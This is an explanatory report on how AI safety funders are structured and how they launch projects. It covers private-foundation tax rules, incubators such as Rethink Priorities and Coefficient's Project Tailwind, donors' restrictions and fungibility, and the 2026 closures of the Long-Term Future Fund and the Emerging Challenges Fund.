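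A private foundation typically gets its money from one family, one company or a few large donors. The IRS's *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation* explains that most private foundations mainly make grants but can also run projects. They must spend at least 5% of the value of their endowment on charitable purposes each year, or about $250,000 for a foundation with $5 million. Exponent Philanthropy's *Six Excise Taxes Every Private Foundation Needs to Know* also describes the penalties for self-dealing, which covers many transactions between a foundation and its insiders. The insider owes 10% at first and may owe another 200% if nobody corrects the problem.

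Tax rules also make some kinds of support harder for a private foundation. The IRS's *Taxable Expenditures of Private Foundations* (1999) lists taxes to discourage lobbying, grants to individuals without the IRS's prior approval, and poorly supervised grants to organisations other than public charities. All three may affect an AI safety funder, since its grantees include policy groups, independent researchers and companies. If the rules on individual grants are a burden, a foundation may find it simpler to employ a researcher.

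A private operating foundation spends most of its money on its own work. The IRS requires it to spend at least 85% of its adjusted net income, or of its minimum investment return (a notional return on its investments) if that is lower, directly on its charitable activities. For example, a foundation with an adjusted net income of $400,000 and a minimum investment return of $500,000 would have to spend at least $340,000 on them. It must also pass one of three tests, which concern its assets, endowment or sources of support. According to the IRS, operating foundations still pay tax on investment income and follow most other foundation rules, but they are exempt from the tax on failing to distribute income. Their donors can deduct gifts of up to 50% of adjusted gross income.

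A public charity has a broader base of support and fewer restrictions than a private foundation, so it can combine grants and projects more easily. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large Philadelphia grantmaker, changed its legal status partly for this reason. As a foundation, it had found it difficult to run the polling and policy-research projects it supported in Washington. Blum (2004), in *Pew Trusts to Combine Groups That Focus on Policy Research*, reports that Pew had paid $72 million since 1995 through hosts such as Georgetown University. The hosts kept a percentage as a fee, and even 5% would have come to $3.6 million.

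Pew became a public charity on 1 January 2004. In April it announced that it would combine seven of these projects in a subsidiary, the Pew Research Center. *Pew Charitable Trusts Establishes New Nonprofit Research Organization* (2004) says the merger would reduce the administrative costs of making grants to several hosts. The subsidiary had its own governing board, which put some distance between the research and Pew's other work.

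Few foundations could do the same. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Big Change Afoot at Pew Trusts* (2003) explains that Pew met the IRS's public-support test partly because its money came from seven separate trusts, each of which counted as a donor. Pew also promised to raise more money from others and to add board members from outside the family. Experts could name only one other sizable foundation that had made the change, the Rockefeller Family Fund, in 1996. Its donors included a group of cousins who were counted separately. The fund still mostly made grants, but it ran some projects itself, including one that became a separate charity, TechRocks.

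A critic warned in The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Pew's Shift to Charity Status Goes Against What Is Best*) that the shift would make it easier for Pew to bring programmes in-house and that Pew would depend less on other nonprofits. Pew replied in the same publication (*Change in Pew's Structure Is in the Public Interest*) that it had promised the courts and the state attorney general not to reduce its support for charitable activities. That promise may not have reassured its roughly 600 grantees, because Pew's own projects could also count as charitable activities.

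An AI safety fund with one wealthy donor would probably have trouble passing the public-support test. It could still run a project under the stricter foundation rules, or do enough of its own work to become an operating foundation. It could also pay a host charity to run the project, as Pew did for years. Hosts charge a fee and have their own limits on what they will do, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers found at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

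## What happened when funders launched projects?

Organisations that launch AI safety projects often publish how many they have launched, but seldom how much work it took. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is an exception. It spent most of 2023 developing ideas for projects against existential risk and looking for people to run them. Ben Snodin, who led the work, described it on the EA Forum at the end of the year, stressing that the views in the post were his own and that he held most of them with fairly low confidence.

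### One launch from 300 ideas

Between April and the start of December, Rethink Priorities put about 2.5 years of full-time work into incubation. Most of it came from a team of four, who had between one and five years' experience working on existential risk. They collected about 300 ideas. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists their criteria as potential impact, cost, possible harm, how easy it would be to run a pilot, and how neglected the problem was. The team seriously considered 19 ideas, looked for founders for four of them, and ended up with one founding team.

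The founders, Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, planned to prepare university students who cared about extreme AI risks for careers in US policy. They were to start in January 2024, and Rethink Priorities had set aside about $65,000 for the launch. Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* asked donors to pay for venues, logistics and contractors during a four-to-six-month pilot, while another funder covered the founders' salaries.

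Rethink Priorities also ran one project itself. Its research had found an opportunity in AI advocacy, and the team spent a further 0.4 staff-years on it from June. Snodin thought the project had helped, but he gave no measure of how much.

He estimated that five full-time staff with similar skills could launch about two projects a year. This assumes the same rate as before, when 2.5 staff-years had produced one launch that was still a few weeks away. Assuming a staff-year costs $150,000, each launch costs $375,000 in staff time before the new organisation spends anything. If half of the new organisations closed within two years, each survivor would have cost $750,000. That could be a good price for an organisation that lasts, but the same money would pay several experienced founders for a year.

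### Why Rethink Priorities stopped

The team had aimed to launch one project by the end of October and was going to be about two months late. Snodin didn't consider this a serious failure, but the team still decided to stop looking for outside founders by default.

Difficulty raising money was a large part of the reason. Funders had a higher bar than Snodin had expected, took longer to decide, and were sceptical of incubation in particular. Some weren't sure the field needed more projects rather than better results from existing ones. They also wondered whether founders do well with other people's ideas, and whether this team would be good at finding strong founders. The shortage of money made the search for founders harder, because the team couldn't offer candidates much financial security.

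The team's choice of scope also made its work harder. The team began with existential risks from any source but narrowed to AI after a couple of months. *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy* (2023) attributes the team's early changes partly to signs that some AI projects had become more tractable. Snodin still thought the narrower focus was right, but it ruled out many possible founders. AI projects tended to need people who already knew the subject and the people working on it. Few of the projects sold a product or gave quick feedback, so ordinary business experience was less useful. Some could do harm if run badly, so the team also wanted founders with a strong motive to reduce the risk.

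A narrower scope therefore affects an incubator differently from a grantmaker. A fund that drops biosecurity no longer needs anyone who can judge biosecurity proposals. When Rethink Priorities dropped its other causes, it lost founders who might have suited those causes. Its staff also moved away from subjects such as civilisational resilience (helping societies withstand and recover from disasters), in which they were stronger, relative to others in the field, than they were in AI.

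Many of the AI ideas also didn't need a new organisation. A research agenda, for instance, might only need an existing laboratory to take it up. A commenter on Snodin's post had come to the same view, and thought a large think tank could often start a project faster than a small team that had to raise money, hire staff and build a reputation.

Snodin was less sure about the supply of founders. The team had run only one full search, for the policy-careers project, and found few candidates who knew much about such careers.

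He also regretted scoring ideas with a weighted list of criteria, much as Nonlinear had planned to do in 2021. The staff knew little about each project when they scored it, and he recalled that the results were close to their first guesses. At least one area that had looked empty turned out to be crowded. He would rather have spent the time learning what the most knowledgeable people in AI safety thought, or studying one area, such as US policy, in depth.

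The Rethink Priorities team planned to consider running important projects in-house while it decided what to do next. The main drawback of in-house projects for a grantmaker is that its staff have less time to make grants. Rethink Priorities had no grant budget and already employed researchers, so it would give up less by running projects than most funds would.

Another of its teams offered people who had already started projects fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity lends a project its legal status and handles its administration. Impala Digital's *Rethink Priorities*, a copy of the organisation's own programme description, reports 71 expressions of interest and 12 supported projects, which had direct costs of $5.1 million in 2023. The projects it sponsored or incubated that year included Epoch, which tracks progress in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.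 In 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that two of its grantmakers had recommended a further $68 million for Epoch over three years.

Epoch's growth is better evidence for hosting capable founders than for giving them ideas. The effect of hosting is also unclear, because people able to build Epoch might have found another charity to host them.

Snodin expected money for AI projects to become much easier to find within one or two years. He was roughly right, since Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. An incubator starting now would have less trouble with funding but would still have to find founders who know the field.

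### What do the launch counts measure?

Other incubators report larger numbers. Halcyon Futures, which Mike McCormick founded in 2023, makes grants to new nonprofits, invests in companies and helps experienced people move into AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. According to Manifund, Halcyon claims to have launched 30 organisations and companies, which have since raised $500 million from other backers. In *Halcyon Futures*, an earlier profile in Founder Lodge's investor directory, McCormick gave the figures as more than 20 organisations and $300 million, and said that Halcyon had "helped founders launch" them.

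BlueDot Impact also publishes results, as does Catalyze Impact, which ran an incubation programme in London in the winter of 2024–25. Each organisation in the table counted its own results.

| Incubator | What it offered | Reported result | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2.5 staff-years and about $65,000 | One founding team | Another funder to pay salaries |
| Halcyon Futures, since 2023 | Up to $500,000 for a career change or $3 million for a nonprofit; investments of up to $5 million, sometimes much more | 30 organisations and companies; 200 career changes | $500 million |
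| Catalyze Impact, winter 2024–25 | A programme with mentors and a network of funders | 11 organisations took part | First funding for some |
| BlueDot's Incubator Week | Five days in San Francisco and up to $200,000 | 50 participants | More than $10 million |

These results aren't comparable, because Rethink Priorities counted only a team it had recruited for its own idea, while Catalyze counted every organisation in its programme. An incubator using Catalyze's definition can raise its total just by admitting more people.

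Neither of Halcyon's totals measures its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without Halcyon. An incubator looks for capable, determined people, who are also the most likely to start an organisation without its help. Suppose 18 of the 30 organisations would have started anyway, six months later on average, and the other 12 never would have. Halcyon would then have added 12 organisations and given the other 18 a combined head start of nine years. If all 30 would have started anyway, Halcyon would have added none, but its published total would be the same.

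Several funders can also count the same launch. A founder might take BlueDot's course, use a grant from Halcyon to leave a job, then get seed money from Coefficient. All three could fairly say they helped launch the organisation, and a donor who added up their totals would count it three times.

The $500 million is even harder to interpret, because other people provided it. Some may have been investors who expect a profit and would never have given the money to charity. Others may have been AI safety donors who would otherwise have supported a different group, in which case Halcyon redirected AI safety funding without increasing it. A single successful company could also account for most of the total.

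Follow-on funding shows that someone else thought the organisations were worth funding. This is more useful if the later funders investigated for themselves than if they relied on Halcyon's recommendation. A better test would compare the founders an incubator accepts with those it narrowly rejects. If most of the rejected founders had working organisations two years later, the incubator probably made little difference to the ones it chose. With only ten founders in each group, though, the comparison would detect only a large effect.

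### Who should run an incubator?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, has advised perhaps two dozen people not to start an incubator. He explained why in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund. (Chen warns that the AI-edited transcript sometimes distorts what the speakers meant.)

Habryka objects that most would-be incubators want to help others do a kind of work they have never done well themselves. He gave the example of a Future of Life Institute (FLI) fellowship that encouraged people to build AI tools for better reasoning although, he said, FLI had built none. He thinks people should start at least one organisation of the kind they want to incubate before they incubate others. By this rule, Kat Woods's experience at Charity Entrepreneurship would have prepared her to incubate global health charities, but not AI safety projects.

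He is somewhat less worried about inexperienced funders. A funder can ask other people for advice and then say yes or no, whereas an incubator tells founders how to run things and shapes the culture of what they build. He still wouldn't have become a funder without first doing good work in the field.

Snodin's advice supports Habryka. He often suggests that people thinking of starting an incubator should first found something themselves, because they would then give better advice, attract better founders and raise money more easily. But his own team's record doesn't clearly show whether founding experience helps. Its members had co-founded two small projects, and they reported to Peter Wildeford, who had helped start Rethink Priorities. Neither project was much like the AI policy organisations they later hoped to launch, so Habryka could say that they had the wrong experience. The team also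 had too little money, which better experience might not have fixed.

The best reply to Habryka is that too few experienced people are starting the projects the field needs. Coefficient's staff write in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want to see. Their examples include policy work in neglected countries, better model specifications (documents that describe how an AI system should behave), and security software for AI companies. If funders wait for people with a strong record in each of these areas to start incubators, the work may not happen in time.

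This reply to Habryka is convincing if the incubator offers something other than advice. A funder that has read hundreds of proposals may know which projects nobody is working on, which experts to introduce a founder to, and how much money is available. It can offer this without having run a security company, and it can hire someone who has run one to advise founders. The reply doesn't work for an incubator that offers only coaching from people who have never done the work.

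Habryka's model is Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley programme in which experienced founders back new companies. He thinks starting it did more than any single company its co-founder Paul Graham could have built. But as Snodin pointed out, Y Combinator mostly helps start-ups that already exist. Its success is therefore better evidence for backing founders who have a plan than for finding founders to carry out a plan the incubator wrote.

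Habryka cautiously favoured Chen's incubator, Surplus, because Chen had already built Manifund and helped build the prediction-market company Manifold. Surplus planned to take 10 to 20 founders for about three months, at roughly $100,000 each. Chen wanted them to start companies rather than charities, partly because customers would soon show them whether anyone valued their product.

Habryka still worried that an incubator for AI projects would launch some people who make the world worse, and that those people would then resist any public discussion of the harm they did. A successful record of founding companies doesn't prevent this and might even make it more likely, since a good founder can build a harmful project faster.

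### Project Tailwind

Coefficient opened Project Tailwind in September 2026, with far more money than Rethink Priorities ever had. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, find a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2–20 million | 18–36 months | Launch the organisation and expand it |
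| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not fixed | Back an exceptional new team or expand a proven one |

If a pre-seed project goes well for three months, Coefficient wants its founders to apply for seed money without waiting for the first grant to run out. Coefficient also encourages founders to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, which should attract people who would have turned down Rethink Priorities.

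According to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, each idea on Tailwind's list is endorsed by a grantmaker who has studied the problem and wants to fund a solution. Founders can also pitch their own ideas, existing teams can apply, and an idea can stay on the list even if someone is already working on it. The list therefore works much like a broad request for proposals, and Coefficient does not rely entirely on founders adopting its ideas.

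Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes several ways to bring in applicants besides the list: a talent-scout programme, a reward for people who refer successful founders, and pitch days with other organisations. Coefficient is particularly interested in staff at the leading AI companies, and thinks many of them could do more good by starting their own projects. These staff know the technology, which was one of the things Rethink Priorities found hard to recruit for, but they may know much less about running an organisation.

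Coefficient also asks applicants to consider whether to found anything at all. It advises them to talk to people already working on the problem, and suggests doing so during a pre-seed grant. If a founder then decides to set up a new team inside an existing organisation, Coefficient will consider funding that too. This arrangement could have suited many of the ideas that Rethink Priorities struggled to incubate.

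Coefficient is hurrying partly because it expects a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money they receive now is worth more than money in two years. But if the donors never arrive, Coefficient will have helped create organisations that only it can afford to keep going.

Tailwind can fund companies if they have a charitable purpose, but it generally expects them to be public-benefit corporations, which commit to a social aim as well as profit. By default, Coefficient keeps no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. According to Manifund, Coefficient donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants might affect. Chen, by contrast, was considering taking about 10% of a company for $100,000. An incubator with a stake benefits when its founders succeed, but it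 also has a reason to prefer the projects that will make the most money.

Tailwind is too new to judge by what it has launched. Before it opened, Coefficient was already backing new organisations led by Geoffrey Irving and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who both had strong reputations. An open call tests whether there are more such people whom its grantmakers don't already know, but it also takes staff time. Coefficient automatically filters out proposals that aren't directly related to catastrophic AI risk or that seem to be AI-generated. It doesn't expect to reply to all the remaining applicants, and may close the call if too many people apply.

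### Organisations that did both

FLI has made research grants since 2015 and also runs its own campaigns. In 2023, for example, it published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. Manifund counts eight FLI grants for 2025, worth $7.08 million. About 60% of the money went to two organisations, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Another $1 million went to HITRECORD, an online media company.

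FLI has since paused its fellowship for PhD students. Its one open programme pays people to make videos and other content about AI safety. In September 2026, FLI asked for more content on the industry's "race-to-replace", the harm advanced systems could cause, and the risk of losing control of them. These grants come close to campaigning, because FLI pays other people to bring its concerns to the public. Its campaign staff may be good judges of such content, but researchers who want money for technical work now have no open FLI programme to apply to.

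The Center on Long-Term Risk has kept its two roles further apart, since its fund can't pay the Center or its projects. The fund has still become less active. It made ten grants in 2024, but only three between January 2025 and March 2026, for $1,300, $5,000 and £1,200. The Center gives no reason on the fund's page. The fund may have received fewer good applications or less money, or the Center's staff may have had more pressing work. Donors who want to support outside research on suffering risks should probably ask why before they give.

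The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) handed off most of its grantmaking. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, and its main work is giving free services to university research groups, which can find it slow to hire people or buy things through their universities. For a time it also made grants with money from Jaan Tallinn. In an announcement quoted in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, BERI said that Critch would oversee the transfer and would probably keep advising Tallinn. By 9 September 2019, according to a reader's update to the post, SFF was running some of Tallinn's grants to organisations.

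The handover wasn't complete. BERI would still make grants to individuals as part of its university collaborations, and it hadn't decided whether to ask Tallinn for money to run another open competition for individuals like the one it ran in 2018.

BERI then became one of SFF's grantees. By July 2022 it had received more than $1.6 million from SFF and over $7 million from Tallinn, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. After the split, BERI no longer had to choose between its own services and outside applicants when it gave away Tallinn's money. SFF took over that choice, but it still has close ties to BERI through Critch, who now sits on the two-person board of the company that runs SFF.

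### From running projects to making grants

BlueDot moved in the opposite direction, from teaching courses to making grants. By 1 November 2026, Manifund had found 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million, not counting its newer seed grants. Only 27 of them, worth about $12,000 in total, were made before 2026. In the first ten months of 2026, BlueDot made about six grants per working day, averaging about $7,300 each. Its website listed 18 staff, none with "grants" in their job title, though two were "Talent Investors".

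BlueDot can work this fast partly because the sums are small and the forms are short. Its courses may also help, because a teacher who has watched someone work for several weeks knows things about them that an application wouldn't show. But BlueDot has a reason to favour its former students, because their later success makes its courses look better.

Coefficient seems to think the arrangement works. In September 2026 it transferred its own programme of grants for people changing careers to BlueDot, with money to support it. Small grants take almost as much checking as large ones, so the transfer frees Coefficient's staff to work on projects the size of Tailwind's. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, and its chief executive plans to increase the staff from 20 to about 50 within a year. It may need the extra staff because it is also building a campus in San Francisco and has started an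 entrepreneurship programme with the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First.

The number of grants measures BlueDot's activity rather than how much good the grants do. A more useful figure would be the share of recipients still working on AI safety or biosecurity a year or two later, compared with similar people who didn't get a grant. Almost all of the grants are too recent for that comparison.

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had run LessWrong and a conference venue for years before it opened Lightcone Commons in July 2026. He had also helped design SFF's process for allocating money, and had come to think that SFF was too cautious about which grants it allowed. In his conversation with Chen, he said the decisive event was SFF's refusal to make quick grants to advocacy groups that had been counting on them. He guessed that the refusal had delayed $3 million to $10 million.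 SFF's chief executive later acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused confusion and delays.

Lightcone's smaller grant programme, the Corrigibility Research Fund, supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. The fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round and is moving to Lightcone Commons for its second.

Lightcone Commons grew much faster than Habryka had planned. He told Chen that about $10 million would be a good size for the first round. At the launch he expected $15–25 million, and by 1 November the website listed about $45 million. Lightcone hasn't published a final total or a list of grantees, although it had expected recommendations around 23 October. The funders seem to have made their decisions, though, because Manifold Markets announced on 1 November that they had agreed to give it $275,000. Lightcone plans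 to close a second round in mid-December and hopes eventually to run one every month.

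## What does a change of scope do to donors?

The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round at Lightcone Commons, but the people who donated that money had not chosen Lightcone Commons. Donors to a pooled fund trust the judgement of particular people within a stated scope. Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity* says the appeal of the charity's own pooled fund is that "you never have to track the field yourself". But donors who don't track the field are the least likely to notice when the people or the scope change.

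A fund can add biosecurity without changing its managers, or hire new managers without changing its scope. A donor who cares about one cause will mind the added scope more, while someone who gave because they trusted a particular manager will mind the change of managers more.

### What is a fund bound to do?

If someone gives $1,000 "for AI safety research" and a charity accepts it on those terms, the gift is restricted. The charity can't lawfully spend it on pandemics just because its managers changed their minds. If the donor attaches no terms, the main legal limit is the charity's own purposes, which are usually broad. A charity that exists to advance science could pay for research on AI one year and on viruses the next.

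Some gift agreements let the charity change the purpose of a restricted gift. Otherwise, a court or regulator can usually approve a new purpose if the old one has become impossible or impractical, but the new one normally has to stay close to what the donor wanted. Enforcement is mostly up to public officials, such as state attorneys general in the United States, who are unlikely to pursue a charity over a $1,000 gift.

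Whether a donor's restriction is binding can depend on how they pay. The AI-only ARM Fund (AI Risk Mitigation Fund) told donors that their gifts would legally go to its host, Effective Ventures, but "are restricted to the ARM Fund". Donors could also give through the platform Every.org, which explains on its page for the fund that it must pass donations to Effective Ventures without restrictions, whatever the donor has asked for. Effective Ventures would probably have respected these donors' wishes, but it was not obliged to.

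Other intermediaries keep similar powers. The CAF American Donor Fund (2019) takes donors' wishes into account but has "final discretion" over whether and when to pay out. Under PayPal Giving Fund's *Donor account policy*, grants to charities are typically unrestricted, and donors who want a restriction should first check that the charity will accept it. The Fund can also send a donation to a similar charity if it can't carry out the donor's recommendation. Donors who give to the Centre for Effective Altruism through the platform RC Forward have to fill in a second form, the Centre's *RC Forward*, to request that their gift support a particular fund. Otherwise, the gift goes towards the Centre's operating costs.

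A restriction to a named fund also depends on the fund's description. If a fund for "AI safety" becomes a fund for "AI safety and biosecurity", earlier gifts probably remain under the old description, but next month's automatic payment may fall under the new one. Under Effective Ventures Foundation's *Terms and Conditions* (2023), changes to the terms take effect as soon as the charity publishes them, and the charity asks people to check for changes before each donation, which few monthly donors will do.

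Donors have to trust a fund on everything except its scope, including how it divides money among the causes within that scope, who manages it and how good a project has to be. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund broke no restriction when it began to spend mostly on AI, because its scope covered both AI and pandemics.

### How much does an AI donor lose?

In this invented example, a donor gives $1,000 to a fund that spends 95% of its money on AI. The donor intends the gift for AI work but doesn't legally restrict it. By the time the fund makes its grants, the AI share has fallen to 60%. AI work now gets $600 of the gift instead of $950, and the fund spends the $350 difference on biosecurity.

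Other funders may then pay for some of the AI projects that the fund no longer supports. If they cover 40% of the $350 gap, or $140, AI work loses $210 overall. The extent to which one donor's money frees or replaces another's is called fungibility.

Fungibility reduces the amount that AI work loses when the fund changes scope, but it also means that the original gift added less to AI work than it seemed to. If other funders would have replaced 40% of any money the fund withdrew, the original $950 added only $570. After the change, the $600 adds $360, so the difference is again $210.

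If the other funders take the $140 from different AI projects, AI work as a whole still loses $350. The loss falls to $210 only if the money would otherwise have gone to something other than AI. For example, a large funder might see the small fund paying for more biosecurity and move $140 of its own biosecurity money to AI. Biosecurity would then gain $210 and AI would lose $210.

What the donor loses in that case depends on what they value:

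| Value of $1 for biosecurity to the donor | Result for the donor, in dollars of AI work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Loses $210 |
| Half as much as $1 for AI | Loses $105 |
| As much as $1 for AI | Loses nothing |
| Twice as much as $1 for AI | Gains $210 |

A donor who shares the fund's wider aims therefore loses nothing as long as its staff can recognise good biosecurity projects, and may gain if the fund moved its money because it had found better projects. Otherwise, the donor may lose even though they approve of the new cause.

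When a broad fund narrows, donors who gave for the causes it drops lose out. Someone who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund mainly for its work on pandemics would have had more reason to complain than someone who gave for its work on AI.

#### When does a restriction help?

The donor in the example might wish they had restricted the gift to AI, but that might have made no difference. Suppose the fund has $1 million a year and plans to spend 60% of its total budget on AI. If it receives another $1,000 restricted to AI, it can spend all of that on AI and move $400 of its unrestricted money from AI to biosecurity. AI spending rises by $600, just as it would have without the restriction. Restrictions change AI spending only when the gifts restricted to AI exceed what the fund wanted to spend on AI anyway.

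Restricting a gift does help at Rethink Priorities, which hosts semi-independent teams called special projects. In a forum discussion, a reader noticed that Rethink Priorities no longer listed any staff under existential security or AI governance, and asked whether unrestricted donations went to the hosted teams. Rethink Priorities answered that they did not, and that donors who wanted to support a special project had to restrict their gift to it. More than 50 people were working on AI in these projects, but an unrestricted donation could go to a different team, which studies how to compare causes and worldviews. Because the special projects get no unrestricted money from Rethink Priorities, it can't offset a restricted gift by giving them less of that money.

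#### How often do other funders fill the gap?

Nobody has measured the 40% in the example, and the true figure probably varies a lot between funds. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, reviewed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund for Giving What We Can and found that it was open about how often it supported projects that someone else, such as a wealthy donor Longview advises, would have funded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed more individuals and new projects, was more likely to support work that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

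The AI donor would lose $70 if other funders filled 80% of the gap at a fund of the first kind, and $315 if they filled only 10% at a fund of the second kind. So a change of scope matters most to donors whose fund supports small, obscure projects.

Townsend didn't see it as a fault for a grant to replace other funders' money, provided that the funders coordinate. In one of the grants he examined, several funders wanted to support the same organisation, and Longview tried to set its share so that the funders wouldn't all hold back in the hope that another would pay. He also looked at Longview's grants outside the public fund, because donations to the fund would free some of Longview's other money. Donors to such a fund are therefore in effect relying on the whole organisation's judgement.

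### How the Long-Term Future Fund used its last money

When its managers decided to leave, the Long-Term Future Fund still had about $3.7 million, roughly three times the grants it recorded in 2025. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead says the managers' duty to donors is to do the most good they can with the money within the fund's scope.

The managers set aside three-quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and longtermist projects, and would remain in charge of that part. If about $2 million of it went to Lightcone Commons, around $800,000 was left for the fund's ordinary process. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, was a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, which could start making grants before it had raised any money. The lead also thought that splitting the balance would let the old team finish without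 lowering its standards to spend the money quickly.

Donors to the old fund did fairly well under this plan. Most of the balance stayed with the people they had chosen, although at Lightcone Commons those people share the judging with other evaluators. The seed grant was also within the old scope, but someone the donors hadn't chosen got to pick the projects. A donor who cared about biosecurity lost more, since the new fund excludes most of it. Returning the money would have been hard because it's difficult to work out whose dollars are left in a pooled fund.

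The new fund's name was meant to make donors judge its team afresh. The seed grant might have weakened that effect by suggesting that the old managers vouched for their successors. Giving What We Can took the grant as a positive signal, since the old managers could have granted the money themselves. However, they were short of time for grantmaking, and their lead was going to advise the new fund, so the grant is weaker evidence about the new team than one from an unconnected funder would be.

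One reader objected that waiving Lightcone's fees did not remove the risk of bias towards friends and former colleagues. The reader accepted that this risk was inevitable in such a small field, but wanted people to acknowledge it openly.

Donors who chose the managers for their knowledge of the field had in a sense accepted this already, but they hadn't agreed to give Lightcone's staff and outside evaluators a say. A list of grants that disclosed close ties between evaluators and recipients would show donors how common such ties were.

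### What did Giving What We Can do?

The closures also affected people who had never given directly to either fund. Since 2023, Giving What We Can has divided the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund between the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund. It had evaluated both and found no clear reason to prefer one. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* declines to apply that conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a similar remit but a different scope and team.

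This seems right, because a good record under one set of managers is weak evidence about another. The old conclusion also had limits. Townsend and a colleague had spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and discussion, and neither had deep expertise in catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest, because it had helped create the Emerging Challenges Fund.

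By December 2025, both funds were among the next in line for a new evaluation, according to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. Anyone relying on Giving What We Can to follow the field for them was still relying on research from 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaking had already shrunk by that December. The fund received about $449,000, £121,000 and €39,000 from Giving What We Can in 2025, according to the transfers listed in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*. Together, these transfers equal a little over half of the grants the Long-Term Future Fund recorded that year.

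Giving What We Can wanted to complete several new evaluations in 2026. It approached eight possible evaluators (its term for organisations that choose where money should go), but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. Giving What We Can used to recommend that fund simply because Longview managed it, as its *Longview Philanthropy* explains, but it now recommends only funds whose managers it has looked into. It hoped for results by December 2026 and was still evaluating the fund on 3 November.

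Donations that arrived before October 2026 go to the final rounds of the two closing funds. Where later donations go depends on the new research. If the nuclear fund does well, it will probably get a share, but Giving What We Can doesn't expect to give it everything, because donors have varied views about which risks matter most. Giving What We Can will hold the rest until it finishes wider evaluations in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to let it assess the Transformative AI Fund then, when that fund should have made some grants to look at.

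Someone who gave for AI safety in October 2026 may therefore wait about six months before their money reaches any AI project. EA Funds, like Coefficient, thinks money for new organisations is especially valuable now. If that is right, the delay could do more harm than a well-informed choice does good. Giving What We Can thinks waiting is better than allocating the money with less information. For donors who disagree, it lists other funds that it hasn't yet evaluated.

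The sums are small by the standards of the field. Between January and July 2026, Giving What We Can transferred about $257,000, £109,000 and €51,000 to the two funds together. Delaying this money by a few months would hardly affect AI safety as a whole, but it could matter to someone waiting for $25,000.

The evaluations in 2027 might find no fund for Giving What We Can to rely on. In that case, its research team expects to choose projects directly, with advice from experts. The fund's name and scope would stay the same, but donors who gave to a fund that followed specialist grantmakers would then have one whose own staff picked the projects.

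### The Emerging Challenges Fund's donors

*Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) invited donations in November 2025 and reported $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year, or about $690 each. Less than a year later, Longview announced that it was closing the fund.

These donors had given on terms that Longview's private funds don't offer. Every grant had to have a public explanation that would make sense to a wide range of people, whereas reports on the private funds go only to their donors. Longview also looked for organisations that could use support from many small donors to show their independence from large funders and AI companies.

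Small donors can still support Longview Philanthropy's nuclear work through Giving What We Can's platform, but not its private Frontier AI Fund. Longview suggested the Risks and Resilience Fund instead. It noted that it had not evaluated that fund in depth and that some of the fund's money had gone to the Emerging Challenges Fund. A donor who followed this suggestion in October would have been among those waiting for the 2027 evaluations.

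### What can a donor check?

Donors can most usefully check a fund's stated scope by comparing it with the fund's recent grants, looking at the amount of money as well as the number of grants. Longview describes all six of the Emerging Challenges Fund's 2025 grants as connected with AI, including work on how AI might speed up the misuse of biology and on AI in arms control. Someone who had given for pandemic preparedness in general could have seen from this that their money was probably going elsewhere.

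A few months of grants may not be enough to judge a small fund. If a fund gives away $1.2 million in 20 grants, a single $120,000 grant for biosecurity is 10% of the total. The public list of grants may also be incomplete. The Transformative AI Fund will leave some sensitive grants out of its database but has promised to include them in quarterly breakdowns by cause. EA Funds wants donors to judge the fund by these reports, not by its launch post.

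An accurate report can still leave out what a donor most needs to know. Townsend found that Longview almost always considered the case against a grant in its private notes, but the public reports on the Emerging Challenges Fund left it out. He blamed his own employer, Giving What We Can, which had written the public reports. The Long-Term Future Fund published less about each grant but gave a more balanced account. If a fund never reports doubts or failures, a donor can ask it for an example of a grant that went badly.

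Donors can also ask how they will hear about changes. When Longview renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund and took over its communications in 2023, all previous donors received an update, although the fund's grantmaking wasn't changing. For the fund's closure, Longview set a cut-off date of 30 September 2026, promised a final report and arranged for Giving What We Can to contact people with recurring donations. Nonlinear's change of scope came up only when a reader asked about it in a comment thread. Monthly donors can check for changes themselves by saving a copy of the fund's stated scope when they start and comparing it with the current one once a year.

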